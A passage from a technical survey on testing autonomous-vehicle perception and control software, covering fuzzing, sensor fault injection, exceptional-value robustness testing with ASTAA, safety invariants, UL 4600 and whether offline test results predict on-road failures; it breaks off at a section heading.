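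The edited labels give the correct answer for the new scene, so the fuzzer can detect when the system misses a pedestrian both before and after the change, which a metamorphic relation can't. The fuzzer still has to fill the gap where the cyclist was and place the lorry believably, which is as difficult as in any other removal or insertion.

Small label errors matter less if the tester compares the system's error rates before and after changing the image, because most of the label errors apply to both versions.

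The fuzzer could also use the labels to decide which scenes count as "new", which could be more useful than relying on neuron coverage. For example, it could keep a scene if it shows a cyclist partly hidden by a lorry at a distance that no earlier test included. A developer can understand such a gap in the tests and judge whether it matters, but can hardly do so for an inactive neuron.

### Learning to ask difficult questions

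Vision-language models take questions as well as images, so a fuzzer can change both. In *FuzzingRL*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to write questions that a larger one, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, would answer incorrectly. The questions cover 24 abilities, such as counting and judging position, and use eight kinds of variation, such as rephrasing, negation and added conditions.

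In each training round, the small model writes several questions about the same image to test the same ability, and the larger model answers them. A question scores 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right and −1 if the image doesn't contain enough information to answer. Without the −1, the small model could learn to ask about things outside the picture. Training then makes the small model more likely to write questions like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write ones like the lowest-scoring one.

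After four rounds, the larger model's accuracy on the generated questions had fallen from 86.6% to 65.5%. Further training kept lowering it, but the questions became less effective against other models. Xu and colleagues therefore stopped after four rounds and tried the questions on five other models:

| Model | Accuracy on the generated questions (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.7 |
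| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 69.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (8B) | 67.5 |

People answered all the questions correctly. Elsewhere, the paper reports a 34.5% error rate for GPT-4o on such questions, which is more than twice the rate in this table and the same as the rate for the model used in training. The paper's comparison between the trained question writer and larger untrained ones depends on the 34.5% figure, so it is unreliable.

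The automatic judge, GPT-4o, also made errors. It rated each answer five times, and people judged the answer when its ratings were inconsistent or had low confidence. Even its consistent, confident ratings matched human judgments only 88% of the time, so training sometimes rewarded questions that the larger model had answered correctly. People judged the answers in the final tests.

The kinds of failure are more useful than the percentages. Models sometimes changed their answer when "closer to you" was reworded as "closer to the camera", tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions, and were much less accurate at counting more than five objects. They also often failed when asked how many cars there would be if 20 more were added. Also asking "How many cars are there?" would help locate that mistake, since a correct answer would show that the problem was the arithmetic or the language rather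 than recognizing the cars. The images were everyday photographs from COCO, so the results don't show how often such mistakes would occur in driving.

### Fuzzing the software around the model

A perception system can also fail when its neural network's output is correct. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages through named channels called topics. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant robot in which one node publishes laser readings and another uses them to estimate the robot's position. A fuzzer for ROS software changes the messages and checks whether a node crashes, stops responding or breaks a safety invariant, such as the restaurant robot's speed limit of 0.8 metres per second.

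RoboFuzz (Kim and Kim, 2022) mutates ROS messages and checks the robot's behaviour against rules for correct operation, so it can find errors that don't cause a crash. Some fuzzers also insert exceptional values such as infinity, but ordinary messages can expose defects too. For example, a node that calculates the average distance to all detected objects would crash if the road were empty and it divided by zero. Fuzzing the detector alone would never reveal this defect, because the detector is correct to send an empty list.

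Code coverage is useful because only certain messages reach some branches of the software. The first message with an empty list may run a branch that no earlier message had run, so the fuzzer keeps that message and changes it further. But coverage of individual nodes can miss timing problems. The nodes run at the same time and update at different rates, as Chur and colleagues point out, so the same messages can have different effects if they arrive in a different order. A fuzzer therefore needs to delay and reorder messages too, and to record exactly when each one arrived so that a developer can reproduce any failure.

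After the developer fixes the division by zero, running the program on the empty list again shows whether the fix works, and the same test can be reused on later versions. A model is harder to fix because retraining it to recognise one blurred pedestrian also changes how it responds to other images.

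## Injecting sensor faults and perception errors that could occur

Fault injection can start from a cause, such as a stone cracking the camera lens, and imitate its effects. A fuzzer, by contrast, can alter an input without regard to what might have caused the change.

### What a fault model specifies

A fault model specifies where a fault occurs, what it does to the data, when it starts and how long it lasts. Most models also specify the fault's strength, such as the angle by which a sensor has turned.

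| Fault | Place | Effect on the data | Start | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked lens | Camera lens | Lines in the same place in every image | A stone hits the lens | Until someone replaces the lens |
| Frozen frame | Image processor or data link | The same old image arrives again and again | Any moment | Half a second, for example |
| Misaligned lidar | Lidar mount | All points rotate by the same angle | The car hits a pothole | Until recalibration |

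If the lidar turns sideways by one degree, a car 50 metres ahead appears 0.87 metres to the side of its true position. A frozen camera frame can look perfect, so an image-quality check won't catch it. If the image stays frozen for half a second at 50 km/h, the vehicle travels about 7 metres before the system gets a new one.

A fault's duration matters because software can often tolerate a brief fault. Engineers call a fault permanent if it lasts until someone repairs it, transient if it occurs once and disappears, and intermittent if it keeps returning, as with a loose connector.

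### A catalogue of camera failures

In *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci examined a vehicle camera part by part and listed 26 ways it can fail. A cracked lens has its own entry, but a frozen image appears only as a possible result of failed distortion correction. They then altered KITTI images to simulate many of these failures, in 130 configurations, and ran six car detectors on them.

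Most scratches and dirt changed the AP of most detectors by less than 5%. Dead pixels and faint bands also did little harm. In the fault model, a failed colour filter removes all colour from the image. This cut the AP of most detectors to below 10%, although people can easily find cars in a black-and-white photograph. A severe change in brightness in only one camera disrupted the two detectors that used a pair of cameras.

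Ceccarelli and Secci tested a trained driving agent in the CARLA simulator that steered from a single camera. It drove 150 routes with clean images and again with each of 17 camera failures, a total of 2,700 runs. The agent had four collisions with clean images, five with one dead pixel and six with banding. A black image, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens were the most harmful. The broken lens is another change that detectors tolerate and a driving system doesn't, although the driving test used only one crack pattern.

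Some runs with a completely black image succeeded because the route was straight and nothing was in the way. Most collisions happened in turns, so a test set with too many straight roads would make the agent look more robust than it is. The camera failures also affected every frame of a run, so the results don't show how the agent would respond if the lens cracked halfway through a turn.

### FADE: searching for harmful faults in a fused system

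A second sensor may compensate for a broken camera. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tian, Ding and colleagues used a tool called FADE to test this on Baidu's Apollo, which combines cameras and lidar. They modelled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. Some are damage to the sensor, such as a broken lens or a lost laser beam, and others come from outside, such as raindrops or interference from another car's lidar.

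Each model has adjustable settings. For raindrops, these include the length, angle and transparency of the streaks. For each fault and traffic scenario, FADE searches the settings as follows:

1. Drive the scenario without a fault, and continue only if the car drives safely.
2. Create four random versions of the fault and drive the same scenario with each.
3. Score each version by how much it shortens the minimum estimated time to collision, and by how far the car departs from its fault-free path.
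4. Combine and alter the best versions, and test the results.
5. Stop when the best four stay the same for three generations.

A violation is a collision, a traffic offence (speeding or running a red light), blocking another road user, or failing to reach a destination that the fault-free car reached. A fault counts as harmful in a scenario only if more than five of its versions cause a violation. Tian and colleagues tested each fault in 100 simulated scenarios and repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives the average number of violations for all lidar faults and half the camera faults.

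| Camera fault | Violations | Lidar fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Turned sensor | 95.0 |
| Colour noise from the image processor | 33.3 | Displaced sensor | 90.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Covered lens | 25.8 | Rain, snow or dirt on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Raindrops | 10.2 | Signals from other lidars | 78.6 |
| White balance shift | 9.4 | Strong light | 65.7 |
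| Turned camera | 0.6 | Lost beams | 60.8 |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | Circuit noise | 51.0 |

The mist scenarios are useful as a control. Apollo drove them many times with slightly altered images and almost never failed, so chance can't explain the high failure numbers elsewhere.

Tian and colleagues conclude that Apollo tolerates lidar faults poorly because it relies on lidar to locate obstacles, while the camera mainly helps to classify them. This explanation is plausible and fits the contrast between a turned camera and a turned lidar. But the counts also depend on how far the search could turn each sensor. The comparison would be unfair if, for example, the lidar could turn by ten degrees and the camera by only one. They acknowledge that the ranges could affect the results and plan to study this.

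The same problem weakens their claim that Apollo copes better with an ageing lidar because it can gradually rely more on other sensors. The experiments didn't include gradual ageing, and the settings chosen for lost beams may simply have been milder.

White balance faults made Apollo misread traffic lights. It mistook a green light for red when the image was reddish, so it stopped and held up traffic, and it mistook a yellow light for green when the image was yellowish and drove through.

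FADE also injects two faults together if they have the same cause, such as strong light that blinds both sensors. This combination led to many more violations, because neither sensor could make up for the data the other had lost. But rain on both sensors averaged 38.7 violations, far fewer than the 85.8 for a dirty lidar alone, perhaps because the lidar fault also covers snow and mud.

To check the search, Tian and colleagues tested the same number of randomly chosen settings, which produced fewer violations. They also compared their faults with similar corruptions from an existing benchmark, using the same search. FADE's overexposure caused 28.1 violations, compared with 9.6 for the benchmark's brighter images. It was therefore more harmful, but the comparison doesn't show whether it was more realistic.

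They then reproduced some of the failures with a real car running Apollo. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at the sensors. Cardboard boxes stood in for other road users. They tested each fault in five rounds of ten cases, all chosen from failures in the simulator.

| Fault on the real car | Simulated failures that recurred |
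|---|---|
| Covered lens | 60% |
| Confetti on the lens | 62% |
| Displaced lidar | 80% |
| Turned lidar | 82% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% |

These figures are good evidence that the simulated failures weren't just artefacts. They don't measure how often a car with a covered lens fails, because Tian and colleagues selected only cases that had already failed. The researchers also report no matching drives of the real car without the faults, so some of the failures may have had other causes.

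### Deleting, inventing and moving objects before they reach the planner

A missed cyclist has the same effect on the planner whether a cracked lens or a poorly trained network caused the miss. A tester can therefore skip the sensors and change the object list directly. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) calls such changes hallucinations and defines six types. In the paper's simulation, a car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five other cars with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h.

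They ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them. Injection multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. Their published coefficients imply that the collision rate rose from about 1.3% of runs to 3.9%. The table gives the results by type, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Injected error | What the planner receives | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|---|
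| Missed detection | One real car is missing | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) |
| Blind region | All cars in one sector are missing | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) |
| Angular drift | Cars appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) |
| Phantom | A car that doesn't exist | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) |
| Latency | Old information | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) |
| Linear drift | Cars appear too near or too far | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) |

The details depended heavily on the junction, so the order of the six types could change at another one. A 25-degree drift to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while drifts to the left had no clear effect. A 0.29-second delay made no significant difference, but a 0.58-second delay tripled the odds.

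The odds also understate the danger of an error when one is present. In half of the test conditions, the software decided once, at the start of each run, whether to inject a permanent error, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so about 82% of these runs had no injected error. If the runs without an error had collisions at the normal rate, roughly a fifth of the runs with a permanent error must have ended in a collision.

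Nascimento and colleagues also report that the smallest distance to another car fell from 8.62 metres to 7.02 metres with injection. The errors alone can't explain this drop. In the conditions with permanent errors, the average fell by 1.73 metres, but even if every injected error had reduced the distance to zero, the average over all these runs would have fallen by only about 0.182 × 8.62 = 1.57 metres. Something else must have differed when the injection software was on, perhaps the timing of the simulation. The collision results look more reliable, because the odds at probabilities of 1% and 5% weren't significantly different from normal.

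In these tests, the simulator supplies the true positions, the software adds some ordinary sensor error, and the injection changes the result. No detector is used, so the tests show how the rest of the vehicle copes with a missing car but not how often a detector would miss one. The rest of the vehicle was a simple controller that looked for gaps in the traffic, and a more cautious planner might do better.

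The timing of the errors has to be realistic too. The intermittent errors were sampled again every 14.5 milliseconds, so at a probability of 10% a car typically disappeared for only about 16 milliseconds at a time. A real detector may miss a pedestrian in shadow for a second or more. Nascimento and colleagues mention other models that learn these longer errors from recorded data.

Injection at this point also covers errors that occur without a fault. A working detector may still miss a pedestrian because she is half hidden. Safety engineers call this a performance insufficiency, and a tester can inject it by deleting pedestrian detections more often when the pedestrians are distant or partly hidden.

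### Damage to the model and the use of several versions

A fault can also alter the detector itself. Radiation or a hardware defect can flip a bit in the memory that stores the detector's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by less than one ten-millionth. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can ruin every later calculation. A tester flips bits at random, runs the damaged model on ordinary images and records which objects it no longer detects. Nascimento and colleagues point out that such studies typically examine the model separately from the rest of the vehicle.

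One protection is to run two or three differently trained versions of the detector and combine their results. Suppose each version independently misses 5% of pedestrians, and damage then makes one version miss all of them.

| Arrangement | Missed, all versions healthy | Missed, one version damaged |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 5% | 100% |
| Two versions, either one is enough | 0.25% | 5% |
| Two versions, both must agree | 9.75% | 100% |
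| Three versions, majority vote | 0.7% | 9.75% |

Accepting a detection from either of two versions gives the fewest misses but also lets through every false alarm from both. A majority vote among three versions rejects an object that only the damaged version detects. But once one version has failed, the vote misses more pedestrians than a single healthy detector, because both remaining versions have to detect each one. The system therefore needs to identify the version that keeps disagreeing with the others and reload its weights.

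It is optimistic to assume that the versions fail independently. If 2% of pedestrians are so hard to see that every version misses them, voting cannot bring the miss rate below 2%. An injection test should therefore damage one version and measure the combined output on real images, rather than multiply the separate error rates.

### Robot arms in a digital twin

*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests robots that handle objects by injecting faults into a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the robot and its surroundings. The eight kinds of fault include hiding an object from the camera, removing the target from an instruction, changing an object's friction, delaying the commands to one arm, and releasing an object before the other arm is ready to take it.

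The tests covered two trained control models on six tasks, such as passing a block from one arm to the other. Some faults don't apply to every model or task, because one model takes no written instructions and only one task has a handover. That left 74 combinations of task, model and fault.

EAST separately records whether the fault took effect, whether the robot encountered the intended danger, whether it broke a safety rule and whether it completed the task. If the records can't confirm that the fault took effect, the test is invalid and doesn't count as a pass. The same check would have shown how many of the junction runs contained an injected error.

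EAST generated tests for all 74 combinations and obtained valid evidence for 63. It exposed the robots to danger about as often as simpler methods did, including one that chose randomly among permitted faults, so its advantage is broader coverage and better records. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task despite breaking a safety rule, so a test that checked only whether the block arrived would have passed all of them.

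### From a fault to a risk estimate

Ordinary image noise at severity 3 has no frequency on the road unless someone measures it. A lidar that works loose has a cause and a rate, and an engineer can use both in a risk estimate:

crashes per hour = faults per hour × hours until someone notices × crashes per hour with the fault.

Suppose a lidar mount shifts once in 10,000 hours of driving, the car drives on for two hours before anyone notices, and a car with a shifted lidar crashes once in 50 hours. The crash rate from this fault is then 1/10,000 × 2 × 1/50, or one crash in 250,000 hours. A self-check that finds the shift within six minutes would cut the rate to one in five million. A stronger bolt would also lower it, by making the mount shift less often.

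The last number has to come from ordinary traffic and shifts of realistic size. FADE's 95 violations in 100 scenarios can't be used for it, because the search was designed to find the most harmful settings.

Fault rates are often unknown. Ceccarelli and Secci built their catalogue with a method that normally ends by ranking each failure by its probability and severity, but they had no reference data for credible ratings. Fleet operators can start estimating rates from their repair records. If a fleet has driven 30,000 hours without a shifted lidar, and its inspections would have found one, the rate is below about one in 10,000 hours with 95% confidence.

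## Injecting faults that could not occur in service

Exceptional values are values that normal operation should never produce, such as an infinite speed for a cyclist, "not a number" (NaN), an image with no pixels, or a timestamp earlier than the one before it. Injecting them is a quick way to find software that doesn't check its inputs.

### Ballista's dictionary of bad values

The method comes from research on operating systems. An operating system offers programs functions, for example to open a file or copy a block of memory, and a faulty program can pass nonsense to any of them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Ballista, a tool that does this on purpose. For each data type, it has a short dictionary of values that often cause trouble, such as the null pointer (a memory address that points to nothing), the largest integer the computer can store, and NaN. Ballista is a specialised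 fuzzer that uses a fixed list of values instead of feedback from earlier runs.

The dictionary also contains ordinary values, such as small positive integers. Suppose a function copies a given number of bytes from one address to another. If an address and the number are both invalid, the function may reject the address and never use the number, which would hide any defect in how it handles the number. Combining valid addresses with an invalid number exposes that defect. A function with three parameters and ten values for each needs only 1,000 tests to cover every combination. Random values would be much less efficient, since a random 32-bit integer has one chance in 4.3 billion of being the largest possible value.

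*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Ballista project tested 30 systems, including versions of Windows from 95 to XP, and that most of them failed more than 10% of the time. The project also found 57 functions that could crash the whole operating system when called once with invalid arguments. In one part of this work, described in *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*, Shelton, Koopman and Devale (2000) ran over two million tests on 237 functions and system calls in six versions of Windows.

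The failure rates depend on which values are in the dictionary. A function that fails on 3 of 20 values has a failure rate of 15%, and adding 20 harmless values would halve that rate without any change to the function. The 57 crashes are more informative, because a single program could cause each of them at any time.

### ASTAA and interception testing

Robots are harder to test this way. A node in a robot may ignore data until the robot has finished starting up, and its response can depend on earlier messages. Its commands also change what the sensors measure next. Hutchison and colleagues, who worked at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center, therefore built ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures), which puts exceptional values into the messages between nodes while the robot is running. A test proceeds as follows:

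1. **Write the specification.** Using the system's documentation, the tester describes the message formats, the startup and shutdown steps, and the safety invariants.
2. **Generate the tests.** Each test is a list of rules of the form "between times t₁ and t₂, set field f to v in every message of type A on channel X". The software picks the times at random and takes v from the dictionary.
3. **Intercept the messages.** ASTAA receives each message before the intended node does, applies any rule that matches, and passes the message on.
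4. **Monitor the run.** The software watches for crashes, hangs and broken invariants, and logs every message.
5. **Simplify the failure.** If the log can reproduce the failure, the software looks for the smallest set of messages that still triggers it, and then for the fields and values that matter.

For example, a rule could set every object's speed to infinity from 12.0 to 12.5 seconds. If the perception system sends ten object lists a second, the rule changes about five of them. The objects' positions and classes do not change.

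Interception suits control loops because it leaves the other data intact. Suppose a controller steers a robot along the middle of a path by repeatedly measuring its position. A tester who replaces the messages with invented ones has to invent the position too. If the invented position stays 20 cm left of the middle, the controller will keep steering right, although the real robot would soon have reached the middle. The test then fails because its data are inconsistent. With interception, the robot's true position keeps arriving, and the tester can corrupt one reading in fifty to see whether the controller remains stable.

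Interception also lets the system reach a state in which a defect can appear. Of the 133 bugs that Hutchison and colleagues could classify by the normal messages they required, 74 appeared only when such messages came before the bad value, after it, or both. One vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because the software compared a negative speed with the limit without first removing the minus sign. Other bugs appeared only after a bad value had spread through the system. For example, a filter might calculate each new average as 0.9 times the old average plus 0.1 times the latest reading. A single NaN reading makes the average NaN, and it stays NaN however many good readings follow.

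Intercepting every message can require changes to the robot's network. Editing a recorded log and replaying it is simpler, and works for components whose output doesn't affect their later input, such as an object detector running on recorded images. More than half of the bugs ASTAA found came from tests of individual subsystems, so a team can find many defects before it tries to intercept messages on a complete robot.

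### The bugs ASTAA found

Over five years, Hutchison and colleagues used ASTAA on 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms, and vehicles for land, sea and air. Because of confidentiality, they analyzed bugs from only 11 projects, more than 150 in all. One bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42% of the bugs, and one message with several bad fields triggered another 22%. Only 8% required repeated bad data. About 5% appeared without any injected value, mostly because of configuration errors.

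Most of the systems were prototypes, and a finished product may have fewer defects of this kind. However, Hutchison and colleagues found similar problems in mature software libraries.

Koopman and Wagner, who also worked on ASTAA, list several defects that matter for perception. The table shows how four of them could arise and a check that might prevent each.

| Injected data | Possible result | Check |
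|---|---|---|
| Image or point cloud with too few values | The program reads past the end of the data and crashes | Compare the stated size with the actual size |
| Very large image or point cloud | The computer runs out of memory | Set a maximum size |
| Old data | The planner uses positions that are no longer correct | Set a maximum age |
| Time that runs backwards | The tracker calculates wrong speeds | Require each timestamp to be later than the last |

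A colour image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels takes up 6,220,800 bytes. If a message lists that size but contains only half the data, a program that relies on the listed size will read whatever comes next in memory. The program may then crash or, worse, treat the extra data as pixels and run pedestrian detection on them.

Time errors can be just as hard to notice. Suppose a cyclist moves 0.5 metres between two frames taken 0.1 seconds apart. The tracker divides distance by time and gets 5 metres per second. If the second timestamp is 0.1 seconds earlier than the first, the result is −5 metres per second, and the cyclist appears to be riding backwards. If the timestamps are equal, the result is infinity, or NaN if the cyclist was standing still, because 0/0 is undefined. So a repeated timestamp can produce infinity or NaN even when every input is an ordinary number.

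ASTAA's testers often left timestamps unchanged because changing them usually made the system reject the message before the test could reach deeper faults. It makes sense to test timestamps in separate runs.

Simple input checks would have prevented most of the bugs. Hutchison and colleagues judged that 58 were preventable by checking individual values, for example by rejecting infinity, and 40 by checking that values agree with each other, such as an image's width, height and size. Neither check would have prevented 14 of the bugs. The checks also need testing, and speed limits are an example of this.

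### How NaN gets past a speed limit

In standard computer arithmetic, every ordering comparison with NaN is false. Suppose a robot's software enforces a speed limit of 5 metres per second by checking whether the commanded speed is greater than 5 and, if so, setting it to 5. This reduces a command of 8 to 5 but leaves a command of NaN unchanged, because "NaN > 5" is false.

One robot that ASTAA tested had a similar defect in the check on its measured speed. When that speed was NaN, the software never found the robot to be above its speed limit, and the robot accelerated indefinitely.

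The developer could reverse the rule and accept a speed only if it is at most 5. This stops NaN but lets through −8, which is too fast in reverse. A range with both a lower and an upper limit stops all three bad values:

| Speed | Set to 5 if speed > 5 | Accept only if speed ≤ 5 | Accept only if −5 ≤ speed ≤ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Becomes 5 | Rejected | Rejected |
| NaN | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
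| −8 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021) found that negative or NaN speed commands broke the limits of several robots they tested. They suspect that developers treated a speed as too high whenever "speed < limit" was false. That rule would explain the negative speeds but not NaN, which it would catch because "NaN < limit" is false. The robots that accepted NaN more likely used the rule in the table's second column.

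Even a correct range check can fail if the software applies it to the wrong quantity. In ArduPilot, open-source software for drones, the speed in each of two directions stayed within the limit while the overall speed exceeded it. For example, moving at 4 metres per second forwards and 4 sideways gives an overall speed of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 metres per second. This happened in normal operation, without any injected value.

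A detector's confidence threshold has the same weakness. A developer can tell the software to discard boxes with a score below 0.5, or to keep only boxes with a score of at least 0.5. The two rules give identical results for every ordinary score, so no ordinary image would reveal which one the developer had used. If the score is NaN, the first rule keeps the box, which could leave a false object in the list, and the second discards it, which could remove a real pedestrian.

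### Why testers need safety invariants

The accelerating robot's software kept running normally, so a test that looked only for software crashes would have passed it. A software crash can be less dangerous than continued operation if the vehicle stops safely when its software fails.

Zizyte and colleagues found that, without safety invariants, testers would have missed 22 of the 27 bugs in one platform for unmanned ground vehicles. Eleven of those 22 required more complex invariants, which involve timing or the system's state. For example, such an invariant might require a robot to come to a full stop within two seconds of someone engaging the emergency brake.

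This platform is not typical, because it was the only one of the five proprietary systems in the study with a concrete safety specification, which gave the testers more rules to check. In the study's table of nine systems, invariants account for 38 of 75 bugs, but only 16 of 48 without the ground vehicle platform. These totals are approximate because the paper's text and table disagree about two of the smaller systems, and because Zizyte and colleagues estimated the number of separate bugs in the open-source robots from the test scenarios and altered fields, without diagnosing each one.

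Crashes and hangs revealed about 69% of the bugs in the earlier ASTAA analysis, a seemingly contrary result, but many of those systems had no safety specification, so testers had little else to look for. The share of bugs that invariants reveal therefore depends largely on how many invariants someone has written. A more robust result is that all nine systems in the later study had at least one bug that a crash check would have missed.

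Testers can write useful invariants without a specification. They can measure the longest normal gap between messages and treat any gap three times as long as a violation. If a perception system normally sends an object list at least every 0.1 seconds, the limit would be 0.3 seconds. Using a check like this, Zizyte and colleagues found potential infinite loops in the ground vehicle platform. Testers can also base invariants on physical limits, such as the rule that a robot's arm must not hit its own body. A simulated Niryo One robot broke this rule after an invalid joystick message.

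### Do impossible inputs prove anything?

A developer might object that the camera never sends half an image and the speed sensor never outputs NaN. If so, the failures these faults cause in testing will never happen in service, and the time spent fixing them would be better spent on a detector that misses pedestrians in the rain. The objection is strongest when a tester injects a faulty value deep inside the software, because in service an earlier component may reject the value before it reaches that point.

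However, a claim that an input is impossible depends on assumptions about the rest of the system, which can be wrong or stop being true. A new camera might send images of a different size, or a clock correction might move the time backwards. Testing one robot with ASTAA revealed that its arm could receive an unlimited negative angle and hit the robot's base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible, but a few weeks later they accidentally triggered the bug on the real robot, seriously damaging the expensive tool at the end of the arm. This is only one case of developers misjudging what is possible, and Hutchison and colleagues don't report how many other dismissed bugs never occurred.

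An impossible input can also expose a defect that possible inputs would trigger. Software that crashes on an image with no pixels may crash when a loose cable cuts a real image short. Koopman and Wagner say that robustness tests find basic design faults, such as missing backup components, and commonly find defects that extensive field testing missed. They give no figures for this claim. Hutchison and colleagues didn't compare ASTAA with other methods, so there is good evidence that ASTAA finds real bugs but little evidence that it finds more than other tests would.

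Another argument for injecting these faults is that the bugs they expose take relatively little work to find and fix. One bad message was enough to trigger most of them, and adding an input check is usually much less work than retraining a detector. Hutchison and colleagues also argue that inputs so close to normal ones are likely to occur in service, but the size of a change doesn't show how often it will occur. Changing one speed to NaN, for example, alters only one field, but a sensor or program may still rarely produce NaN.

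Random injection may also be a slow way to find faults that endanger a whole vehicle. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu, and several weeks of random injection found no safety-critical faults. Their tool DriveFI, which uses machine learning to choose the faults and driving situations likely to do the most harm, found 561 in less than four hours. They studied accidental faults rather than dictionary values, so the result doesn't contradict ASTAA's. But it is a reason not to assume that a few random bad values will reveal how a complete car can fail.

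Testers can partly settle the dispute by checking whether a bad value can reach the defect. *Robustness Inside Out Testing* (Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, 2020) starts with a defect in a small unit of software and works outwards, looking for an input at an external interface that triggers it. If testers find one, the developer can no longer claim that other components prevent the failure. If they don't, the defect is less urgent, but the developer should still record which component blocks the bad value, so that nobody unknowingly removes that protection later.

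### What these tests cannot measure

Estimating a failure rate in service requires knowing how often the inputs that cause failures occur, so a failure caused by an impossible input cannot contribute to the estimate. Fault injection can contribute to a risk estimate when the injected faults represent real ones. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied fault injection as a way to support probabilistic risk assessment of digital control systems.

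The tests also don't measure detection accuracy. A detector could reject every malformed image and still miss every pedestrian in the valid ones. Input checks don't catch wrong values that look normal. If the object list puts a pedestrian at 12 metres when she is 8 metres away, the number is still finite, positive and within range. Chur and colleagues describe fuzzing that looks for weaknesses in a robot's control software by injecting such values, including false distance readings that fit the robot's state and surroundings.

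A car can still be in danger after it rejects a bad value. If it rejects several camera frames in a row, it keeps moving without a new image, so the tester should let the run continue and check that the car slows down or switches to another sensor. Hutchison and colleagues recommend that a failing node report its error to the rest of the system and never restart silently.

### What UL 4600 requires

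Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published the first edition of the voluntary standard UL 4600 in April 2020. The most recent edition listed by the American National Standards Institute is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The standard calls for a safety case from the developer, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each clause states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements" that help the developer avoid overlooking anything relevant.

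According to Zizyte and colleagues, who cite the 2020 edition, UL 4600 requires both fault injection testing and run-time monitoring, which checks that the system responds correctly to faults and that the assumptions in the safety case hold. It doesn't require developers to use the two together, but Zizyte and colleagues argue that they should, because a monitor can reveal injected faults that break a safety rule without causing a crash. Exceptional values cover only part of the fault injection requirement, namely some sensor and network faults and bad output from untrusted software.

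ANSI/UL 4600 sets no pass mark for these tests. An independent assessor has to review the safety case, but the assessor can come from inside the company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors.

Without a pass mark, a developer gains little by reporting that a vehicle survived 10,000 injected faults. A more useful claim would be that no single invalid field in the object list can make the vehicle exceed its speed limit. The evidence would list the fields and values tested, the driving situations and the monitor's results, so that an assessor could see gaps such as a lack of tests in reverse.

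## Whether failures on recorded data predict failures on the road

In a recording, the car's path is already fixed, so a wrong output can't change what the car does. If adding fog to a recording makes a detector miss 10% of the pedestrians, the developer still doesn't know whether the car would have hit anyone.

### Why the same score can lead to different driving

Steering errors add up when they all point the same way. Suppose two networks are each wrong by 1 degree in every frame, but one alternates between left and right while the other always errs to the left. The average size of their errors is the same. The first car wobbles slightly, but if the second heads 1 degree off course at 30 km/h, it will be 1.5 metres from the middle of its lane after about ten seconds. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues recorded such a case in a simulator (*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their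 Online Testing?*, 2021). The network's error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane when the network steered. An offline test can't reveal the drift, because each new image shows the road from the correct position.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, point out that recordings contain hardly any near-collisions, so the average error on them mostly reflects easy driving. The usual error measures also treat a wrong move to the left as no better or worse than an equally large one to the right, even if only one of those lanes has a car in it.

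The timing of a detector's errors matters. Suppose a pedestrian is visible in 100 frames and the detector misses her in ten of them. Recall is 90% whether it misses every tenth frame or ten in a row, but a tracker can bridge a one-frame gap much more easily than a ten-frame one.

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for such harmful gaps. They first deleted one vehicle from the perception output for a whole simulated drive. If this caused a crash, they looked for the shortest gap that still caused one. A random search then restored more detections as long as the crash still happened. The resulting perception outputs scored very highly on standard detection measures but still made both tested planners fail. However, these failures were isolated, which suggests that slightly different errors would often have been harmless.

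An error's position can matter more than its size. According to *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), missing an object behind the car has no effect on a planner that never reverses, while the most critical errors lie along the car's future path. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) distinguishes safe from unsafe detection errors. A car stops early if its detector places a stopped van a metre too close, but it may hit the van if the detector places it a metre too far away. Both boxes have the same IoU with the true box, so they count the same towards AP.

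### Earlier comparisons in simulators

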